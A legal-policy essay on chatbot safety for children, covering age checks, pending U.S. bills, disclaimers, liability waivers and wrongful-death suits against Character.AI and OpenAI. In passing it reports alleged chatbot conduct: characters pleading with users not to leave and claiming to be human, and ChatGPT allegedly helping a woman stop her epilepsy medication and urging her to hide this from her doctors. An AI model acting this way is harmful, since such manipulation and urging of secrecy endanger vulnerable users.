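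Ambrose (2026) opposes both age verification and blanket bans in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Ambrose considers them ineffective methods copied from social media laws and prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Preferring safeguards makes sense because several of the most useful ones need no age check. A company can stop its characters from pleading with users not to leave, or from claiming to be human when someone sincerely asks, without knowing any user's age. Parental controls do need an age check, because a child who has passed as an adult has no parent linked to the account.

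Adults may reasonably want romantic or sexual roleplay, but a 14-year-old should not have it, so a company that offers it has to tell the two apart. Even an imperfect age test is well worth having for this purpose, provided that adults it wrongly flags as minors can correct the mistake without the company permanently keeping a copy of their passports.

### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

Character.AI phased in its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, first limiting them to two hours a day and then reducing the limit until the ban began in November 2025. It used its own age prediction model and checks by outside firms to identify minors. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters. Duffy reports that the company acknowledged "questions that have been raised about how teens do, and should, interact" with the technology.

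A spokesperson confirmed to Tulfo and Liu that the company had removed the feature for minors, but the company has published no error rates, so it is unclear how many minors still get through. Kentucky's complaint cites a test that December in which researchers got in with a false age. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the researchers were adults and wrote like adults, software that judges behaviour would have been right to let them in. The test does show that entering a false age was still enough to start chatting, so a real 14-year-old could presumably have had at least a few conversations before the software identified him as a minor.

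OpenAI introduced age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. The company said its software uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and how usage changes over time. If the software classifies someone as probably under 18, or the result is uncertain, ChatGPT applies extra restrictions, for example on sexual and violent roleplay. Adults can lift these restrictions by proving their age to an outside firm with a selfie or a document.

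The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that this system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would miss 1.2 million of the 10 million minors in the example above, slightly more than the invented test does. The figure is second-hand and may be out of date, and it doesn't include the share of adults the system misclassifies as minors. OpenAI could publish both error rates and let outsiders test them.

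Still, 12% is much better than an age gate could do with children who have already lied about their age. The children who were caught may not be safer, though, because a restricted ChatGPT may still become a teenager's closest confidant.

### The GUARD Act

Two U.S. Senate bills would change what companies must know about their users' ages. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), or GUARD Act, would require companies to verify the age of everyone who uses an "AI companion" and bar anyone under 18. A company could not rely solely on a birth date the user typed in. It could use an identity document, or age information that a bank, an operating system or an app store had taken from one. It could also use any other "commercially reasonable method" that establishes with reasonable certainty whether a user is an adult, which might include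 estimating age from the user's face.

The bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction and either has a persistent character or shows signs of affection. A chatbot can also qualify by engaging with a user's "emotional disclosures", so a court might decide that ChatGPT was a companion for Raine but not for someone who uses it to write spreadsheets.

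The bill would also require every chatbot to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human and to answer truthfully when asked. No chatbot could claim to be a licensed professional. The bill would make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it draws minors into sexually explicit conduct or pushes them towards suicide, with a fine of up to $250,000 per offence. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), the Judiciary Committee dropped a requirement to repeat the non-human reminder every 30 minutes. It also limited the age checks to companion chatbots. The committee then approved the bill 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, although Senator Alex Padilla, who voted for it, had doubts about the security of the data.

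The bill limits how much of this data companies may collect and forbids them to sell it. They may keep it only as long as it takes to verify a user or comply with the law, but since they would have to re-verify users periodically, some may claim to need it for years.

On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. This seems careless, because some users depend heavily on their companions, and suddenly losing them could endanger the teenagers the bill is meant to protect. Character.AI's gradual limit was kinder, and Congress could easily require something similar.

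The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill. EFF objected to an earlier version because it gave parents no way to consent and users no way to appeal when a company got their age wrong. The committee's version still includes neither, though a company could let users try a second way to prove their age. EFF complains that under the narrower version, a parent on military deployment who set up an AI storyteller for a young child might still have to hand over sensitive information. The bill would probably be worse for the family than EFF describes, because no age check would let the child use a storyteller that counted as a companion.

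### The CHATBOT Act

The U.S. Senate's *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, would let minors use chatbots with a parent's involvement. As introduced in April 2026, it would require a parent-controlled family account for a child under 13 and verifiable parental consent for a teenager. In a family account, parents could limit the time a child spends with the chatbot, turn off notifications and read every conversation. The bill would bar companies from using a minor's personal data for targeted advertising. It covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, so it might not have covered "Big sis Billie" on Facebook Messenger.

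These duties apply when the company "knows" that a user is a minor. Unlike COPPA, the bill includes knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", and the authorities would ask whether a reasonable person would have known. The bill also states that companies do not have to install an age gate or verify anyone's age.

| | Ages covered | When the company's duties begin | Effect of a false birth date |
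|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA (in force) | Under 13 | When a service is aimed at children or the company actually knows a user's age | The company may usually rely on it |
| CHATBOT Act (bill) | Under 18 | When the company knows, or a reasonable person would have known | Other evidence can outweigh it |
| GUARD Act (bill) | Under 18 | When the company offers an AI companion | It is not enough to let the user in |

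Nhando (2026) objects in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* that a child who misstates her age would lose most of the CHATBOT Act's protections. That is probably true in her first week but less so later. Leo entered a false birth year and then talked about his ninth-grade teachers for five months, so a reasonable person would have known he was a minor. The Raine family alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. If so, OpenAI would have known his age by any standard.

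The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* makes the opposite complaint, that such a vague standard encourages companies to collect more data. A cautious company might check everyone's age, even though the bill doesn't require it. But the company in Leo's case already had the information, and requiring a company to act on what users have plainly told it does little harm to privacy.

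Nhando also pointed out in May that neither bill would require a company to act on any of the 377 messages that OpenAI's software allegedly flagged in Raine's chats. The Senate Commerce Committee has since amended the CHATBOT Act. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to prevent chatbots from materially assisting suicide or sharing obscene content with minors, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Senator Ted Cruz, the bill's main sponsor, said companies would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and notify the parent if there is a family account, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. OpenAI says ChatGPT already gave Raine such referrals, so the change in his case would have been the message to a parent. That would have depended on his parents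 having set up a family account, which the bill as introduced makes optional for teenagers.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved both bills on 5 August 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*, 2026). Neither appears to have had a vote in the full Senate since. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

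A New York law that the governor signed on 28 October 2026 bars companies from offering minors AI companions that claim to have human feelings, flatter them or encourage them to keep secrets, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. The law takes effect in January 2027 and relies on age assurance rules that the state designed for social media. A child who passes as an adult loses these protections, which is a reason to ban the worst features, such as urging secrecy, for everyone.

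### When the company expected the lie

People who lie usually have a weaker complaint afterwards, because the other person believed them in good faith. Few people, for example, would blame a landlord for unpaid rent if the tenant had forged their references. A chatbot company is in a different position if it asks millions of people for their birth date while knowing that many children will give a false one. It doesn't know which answers are false, but it knows roughly how many are, and it can design the product accordingly.

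However, every company knows that any age check will sometimes fail. A shopkeeper who checks every customer's ID expects a good forgery to fool him occasionally, and we don't hold him responsible for every beer a 17-year-old buys that way. So expecting some users to lie can't be enough to make a company responsible for every lie. It also matters whether the company could have caught more of the lies at a reasonable cost, or made the product safer for the children it was bound to miss. A company that used only an age gate in 2025, when better methods were on sale and its own chat records were full of references to school, did much less than the shopkeeper.

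The purpose of an age limit counts in the child's favour too. Companies and lawmakers set such limits because children judge certain risks badly. It would be odd to treat a child's bad judgement in ignoring the limit as the reason why he must bear the loss. This argument is very strong for a child of 10 and weaker for a boy of 17 who borrows his brother's passport, defeats a face check and knows exactly which content the company was trying to keep from him. The false answer should therefore reduce the company's share of responsibility by more when the child is older and the check was harder to beat. For a false birth date typed into a box, the reduction should be close to nothing. (The law has separate rules on whether a minor can cancel a contract he made.)

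### What falls to parents

Parents sometimes help their children lie about their age. In 2011 danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14 for *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age*. More than half of those with a 12-year-old said the child had a Facebook account, although the minimum age was 13. Most of these parents knew when the child joined, and about three-quarters helped create the account. In Ofcom's 2022 survey, up to two-thirds of 8- to 12-year-olds with a profile had help setting it up from a parent or guardian.

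A parent who enters a false birth date for her son is partly responsible for what follows, but how much depends on what she could have known. The parents in 2011 mostly wanted their children to be able to talk to friends and relatives. A mother who helps with a chatbot account may likewise expect her son to use it for homework. Garcia testified that she believed her son was using "something like a video game", according to Nhando. She could not have learned from the age limit or the disclaimer that the chatbot might become his closest relationship.

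Parents can reasonably be expected to ask what an app does and to use the controls a company offers, but not to supervise conversations they can't see. A parent who ignores a clear alert from the company bears much more of the responsibility. Even then, her carelessness is a better reason to reduce her compensation for her own loss than to reduce what the company owes her injured child, who chose neither his parents nor the chatbot's design.

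Giving parents more control puts some teenagers at risk. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that the bill imposes a one-size-fits-all rule on families. A boy whose father hits him may want to ask a chatbot what to do, and a full record of the conversation would go to his father. Most parents are not like that, and a parent is probably the best person to tell when a child is in danger. But a company that alerts parents should also be able to refer a child to someone outside the family, and it should tell the child beforehand who can read the conversation.

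## What courts let notices and terms do

A child who enters a false birth date usually accepts a contract at about the same time. If the company later tries to enforce that contract, a court has to decide whether it binds the child. Courts have decided few such questions about chatbots, and readers can easily read too much into the decisions. A judge who refuses to dismiss a suit has found only that it could succeed if the allegations were true, and a settlement decides nothing about the law.

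| Case | Harm | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | A passenger overpaid for flights | Tribunal ordered the airline to pay |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT invented an accusation against a radio host | Judgment for OpenAI without a trial |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A 14-year-old died | Judge let most claims go ahead, then the parties settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and related Californian cases | Several users died or suffered psychological harm | Apparently no ruling on the terms of use |

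Only the first two cases ended in a decision about who was liable, and neither involved a physical injury.

### Whether a disclaimer can defeat a claim

A disclaimer helps the company that posts it if it affects something the plaintiff has to prove, but it gives no general protection. In a defamation case, for example, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable reader would have taken the statement as fact, and a disclaimer can make that harder to show.

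Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, lost his suit against OpenAI partly on this point. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and the summary included a made-up accusation that Walters had embezzled money from a gun rights foundation. Walters sued in Georgia, where Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024, in a single page "without much explanation", according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*. She gave judgment for OpenAI in May 2025.

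Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent reasons for that judgment. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the accusation as "actual facts". Riehl had seen OpenAI's repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. ChatGPT had also warned him that it couldn't open the link he gave it, according to a commentary from the Washington think tank AEI. A summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), adds that Riehl admitted he had not believed the accusation.

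Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's finding that OpenAI had made substantial efforts to avoid such errors and to warn users about them. The disclaimers therefore helped OpenAI twice, but it would have won without them because Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

Walters himself had not agreed to anything, but the disclaimers counted against him because they affected what Riehl could reasonably believe. A false accusation damages someone's reputation only if a reader takes it seriously, so a notice that stops the reader from believing it also prevents the harm. That reasoning doesn't extend to companion chatbots, whose users can be harmed even when they know that every word comes from a program.

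OpenAI also cited its contract. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company argued that ChatGPT was only "a private drafting tool" and that its users were responsible for what it wrote. None of the three reasons for the judgment depends on that argument.

The ruling is also narrow, because Cason wrote about "a reasonable user like Riehl". Someone who receives a pasted answer without the disclaimer might reasonably believe it. Goldman, who teaches internet law in California, notes that suits of this kind would be pointless if disclaimers alone could defeat them. Because the ruling came from a Georgia trial court, it doesn't bind other courts on whether disclaimers are enough.

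A year earlier, Air Canada had lost a small claims case over its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which allowed no reduction after the trip. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused the refund.

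Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on its website. The tribunal called the first argument "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the website. It rejected the second because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

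California has since passed a law restricting Air Canada's first argument. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026), the law bars AI companies from claiming in their defence that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously.

The tribunal gave no weight to the linked page, which was a kind of notice. But *Moffatt* isn't a ruling against disclaimers, since the decision mentions no warning in the chat that the chatbot could be wrong. Air Canada's contract defence failed because the airline described its terms but didn't give the tribunal a copy, so a better-prepared company might have won on that point. In a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls the ruling "a low-level decision" that analyses the problem rather superficially.

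The two decisions had different outcomes, but they conflict less than they seem to. Riehl had several reasons to doubt ChatGPT's account of a lawsuit it couldn't access. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares, which an ordinary customer would expect it to know.

### Whether a warning can replace a safer design

Different rules apply when a product injures someone. American courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the law on defective products. It becomes law only where a court adopts it. Under section 2, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks and the lack of that design makes the product not reasonably safe. An inadequate warning is a separate defect under the same section.

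Under comment l, an explanatory note to section 2, a company that can reasonably design a risk out of its product must generally do so rather than post a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. Warnings may not reach users, and users may be inattentive or lack the motivation to follow them. In one illustration, a worker loses his balance on the back step of a moving garbage truck and catches his foot in the compactor. The truck carried a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. He can still argue that the truck needed a guard, because a warning can't stop someone from slipping.

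The previous Restatement, from 1965, was much more favorable to companies. A seller who gave a warning could assume that people would read and heed it, and a product that was safe when they did was not considered defective. Under that rule, a chatbot company with a good enough warning might not have to change its product.

Comment l still helps companies when no reasonable design would remove a risk, because an adequate warning is then normally enough. ChatGPT's remaining factual errors may be a risk of this kind, since OpenAI says it cannot eliminate them. But a company can stop a character from pleading with a user who wants to log off, so a warning that characters sometimes plead would be a poor substitute for doing so.

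In Megan Garcia's suit, Character Technologies argued that product liability rules did not apply because Character.AI was a service. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, partly disagreed in May 2025. Her order treats the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia's complaints about design included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Her complaints about content included what the characters had said about sex and suicide.

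Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that its design is itself expression. He has a point about the mannerisms, which consist partly of words such as "uhm". The argument is less convincing for a missing age check, which expresses nothing to the user. Goldman also thought that an app could not be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment barred governments from requiring them online. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, so his argument no longer holds as broadly as he put it.

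Conway dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let Garcia argue that the company had deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people. The company objected that Garcia had not alleged that any deception harmed her son. Conway replied that the complaint alleged he believed the characters were real, though it never specifically alleged that he believed the therapist characters were licensed.

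The order did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Conway also declined to decide "at this stage" whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, after an analysis that FIRE calls "cursory". Garcia's lawyer said in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) that the court "did not pick winners or losers". Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* nevertheless treats the order as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to apply product rules to software. Under strict liability, a maker can owe compensation for a defect even if it was careful.

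In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The settlement ended Garcia's case before a jury heard it or an appeals court reviewed the order. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it. Even a trial might not have tested comment l, because Florida adopted the main product liability section of the older Restatement, and its Supreme Court declined in 2015 to replace it with the newer design test.

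### Whether a clause can exclude liability for injury or death

The law limits liability clauses, such as those that put use at the customer's "sole risk", more directly than it limits warnings.

Section 1668 of the California Civil Code voids contracts meant to exempt someone from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or breaking the law, even through negligence. A company that negligently breached its duties under SB 243 therefore probably couldn't use its terms to escape liability. Section 1668 contains no rule on whether a contract can excuse ordinary negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care where no statute is involved.

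In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had made a patient sign a release before admitting him, and he later sued over negligent treatment. The California Supreme Court held that a release is void if it affects the public interest, and it listed six typical features of such agreements, not all of which have to be present. No court seems to have applied the list to a chatbot, but a rough comparison is possible.

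| Feature listed in *Tunkl* | A chatbot company |
|---|---|
| The business is suitable for public regulation | Yes, and several legislatures already regulate it |
| The service is very important to the public, often a practical necessity | Disputable |
| The company offers it to any member of the public | Yes, above the minimum age |
| The company has much more bargaining power | Yes |
| The contract is standard, and customers can't pay extra for protection against negligence | Yes |
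| The customer is under the company's control and exposed to its carelessness | Partly, because she can close the app |

California courts have often upheld waivers for gyms and parachute jumps because hardly anyone needs these activities. OpenAI will have trouble presenting ChatGPT as recreation, since CNA cites an OpenAI report that 40 million users ask it about healthcare every day. A companion chatbot looks more like recreation, so its waiver might be more likely to survive *Tunkl*, even though a companion chatbot is more likely to create dependence.

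Even a valid waiver has limits. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a 14-year-old girl with disabilities drowned at a summer camp after her mother had signed a release. The California Supreme Court held that such a release generally can't cover gross negligence, which is an extreme departure from ordinary care. If the Raines can prove that there were hundreds of self-harm flags, they could argue that continuing the conversation after them was grossly negligent.

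In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), a dispute between two businesses, the California Supreme Court held that section 1668 stops a company from limiting damages for wilful injury, as well as from excluding them completely. A $100 cap therefore wouldn't limit a company's liability for wilful injury. The ruling doesn't void every cap on damages for ordinary negligence.

Product law is stricter. Under section 18 of the third Restatement, disclaimers and waivers by sellers of new products do not bar or reduce a valid product liability claim for harm to a person. If a court treats a chatbot as a product and follows section 18, both the "sole risk" clause and the cap are nearly useless against a claim for physical injury. If it treats the chatbot as a service, the family has to argue about *Tunkl* and gross negligence.

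A contract also can't normally take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it, such as Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother.

The rule is simpler in the European Union, where Article 15 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive forbids contract terms that limit or exclude a company's liability to an injured person under the directive. The 1985 directive had a similar rule, but the new one expressly counts software as a product, which is the bigger change for chatbots. The new directive also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, and according to its preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

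The directive applies, through national laws, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An older chatbot may be covered once the company substantially modifies it, for instance with an update. The preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, and companies will probably argue that a chatbot's answers are information. A court may still award less if the injured person was partly at fault, so a user who ignored a clear warning could lose part of her compensation.

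### Whether a company can hold a minor to its terms

In most of the United States, a person under 18 can make a contract but can also cancel it, which lawyers call disaffirming. The rule protects minors from bad bargains, including ones they understood. California's Family Code lets a minor cancel before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, with some exceptions. If the minor dies within that period, the heirs or the estate's representative can cancel.

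A California appeals court applied the rule that minors can cancel contracts to online terms in *J.R. v. Electronic Arts* (2024). A minor who had spent money in a video game cancelled the company's whole user agreement, and the court refused to send him to arbitration under it. But in *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2008), a federal judge in Virginia held school students to the terms of Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, because they had accepted their benefits. States differ on whether a minor who lied about his age can still cancel, so a false birth date entered at an age gate may affect whether the contract binds him more than it should affect who is blamed.

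Garcia cancelled any contract her son had made with Character.AI, partly to support a claim for unjust enrichment. This is a claim to recover a benefit the company should not keep, in this case his subscription fees and personal data. A valid contract on the same subject would normally block it. Without deciding whether the cancellation was valid, Conway let the claim go ahead because Garcia disputed that there was a contract.

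The mother who testified to the Senate as Jane Doe uses the initials A.F. in her lawsuit. *Testimony of A.F* (A.F., 2025) gives more detail about the contract that Character.AI said her son had accepted at 15. According to her, the company made clear that the family would be "stuck in appeals for years" unless they agreed to arbitrate. The family then filed for arbitration to have the contract declared void, but the company refused to take part. She also said the company had forced her son to give evidence while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the people treating him.

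This is only her account, but a warning about years of appeals would have been realistic. A company that asks a federal court to order arbitration and loses can appeal immediately. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023), the trial court must pause the case until the appeal is over. A family with a strong right to cancel can therefore still spend a year or more establishing it. No court seems to have ruled on whether A.F.'s son could cancel.

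A parent's signature can strengthen the company's position. California courts have enforced releases that parents signed for their children, at least for ordinary negligence. Florida's Supreme Court refused to enforce one for a commercial activity in *Kirton v. Fields* (2008). OpenAI requires parental permission for minors, but it isn't clear that a parent who tells her son he may use ChatGPT has waived his right to sue.

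Cancelling the contract removes the liability cap, the arbitration clause and the deadline for claims, but not the disclaimer in the chat. A jury could still hear that the boy had read "this is not a real person" every day, and would have to decide how much that mattered.

### OpenAI's terms in the California cases

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's defence that Adam Raine broke its terms of use. The company's answer to the Raine family's suit is a pleading, a statement of what it will try to prove. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also cited the term under which users agree not to rely on output as their "sole source of truth or factual information". That term hardly addresses the Raines' main complaint, which isn't about factual errors.

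The rulings so far are about procedure. A court order brought twelve cases together in February, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The cases came from several counties and shared questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. The order, the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lets the cases proceed together but does not rule on their merits.

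Two court rulings in April 2026 left open what terms of use can do. In the separate federal suit by Soelberg's estate, OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case because the estate of Soelberg's mother was already suing in state court. Legal Newsline reports that Seeborg refused because whether ChatGPT contributed to her death is not quite the same question as whether it contributed to his suicide. In the other case, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked and hand over his chat logs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* quotes the plaintiff's lawyer, who complained that OpenAI had refused to act for months. OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it first learned of the situation.

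Cases involving adults will probably test those terms hardest. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a legal blog, quotes the plaintiffs' description of eight of the cases. Five involve deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The families of the three adults can't argue that the person who died was too young to be bound by the terms, so they will have to rely on section 1668, on *Tunkl*, or on the rule that waivers don't defeat product claims.

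Even if OpenAI proves misuse, it may still be partly liable. California courts compare the fault of the two sides, including in product cases, and reduce the compensation by the injured person's share of the fault. Misuse generally excuses a company completely only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, which is hard to argue about a use that OpenAI's own rules forbid.

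On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Suits over a missing warning

In many of the newer suits, plaintiffs argue that the companies should have given more warning. Sam Nelson died of an accidental overdose at 19 after allegedly getting advice on drugs from ChatGPT. His parents sued in May 2026 for defective design and failure to warn. Soelberg's estate also pleads failure to warn, as do the complaints in *Lines v. OpenAI* and a November 2026 suit over Google's chatbot Gemini.

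The claim is attractive because the family can use the company's main defence against the company. If OpenAI says it told users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, the family can reply that it never told them the chatbot might reinforce a delusion or become less reliable in a long conversation, which was the danger they needed to know about. A company that has already posted several notices will find it hard to argue that one more would have been impractical. The family also doesn't have to show how the company could have built a better chatbot.

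But the family has to show that a warning would have made a difference. Conway explains in the order that, in Florida, a plaintiff who did not read a product's warning label cannot blame the injury on what the label left out. A plaintiff who already knew of the danger cannot do so either. Evidence that users don't read or heed warnings therefore makes it harder to prove that another one would have saved somebody.

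Some states ease the problem by presuming that the user would have heeded an adequate warning, though California courts generally have not. Garcia instead alleged that if she herself had known of the dangers, she would have kept her son off the app and looked for more help. The defendants replied that she had not alleged any habit of reading software warnings or using parental controls. Conway held that she didn't have to at that stage, so the claim survived.

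Goldman asks whether Garcia had used the service at all, and so whether she would have seen the warning she wanted. That's a fair question about a warning inside the chat, but a company could also reach parents elsewhere, such as in the app store or when they pay for a subscription. Warning parents makes sense because they are more likely to act on the warning than a 14-year-old who is attached to a chatbot.

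Companies may worry that improving a notice will look like an admission that the old one was inadequate. In federal court, a family generally can't use a later warning to prove that the company was wrong not to give one earlier. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a strict liability case, the California Supreme Court let jurors hear about a safety improvement made after the accident. The court doubted that this would discourage improvements, because a mass producer that left a defect in place would risk many more injuries and lawsuits. Under *Ault*, lawyers in the coordinated cases may be able to point to what OpenAI changed after Raine's death.

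A successful failure-to-warn claim might lead only to longer warnings. The suit over Bowen Wan's death shows why families usually plead a design defect as well. Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly helped her stop taking her medicine and urged her not to tell her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents argue that OpenAI's rulebook firmly prohibited reproducing copyrighted text but gave lower priority to guidance on medical advice. Their complaint states that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not answered them in court when the suit was reported in October. If they are true, a line telling Wan to consult a doctor would not have been enough, because the chatbot was also telling her not to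 involve her doctors.
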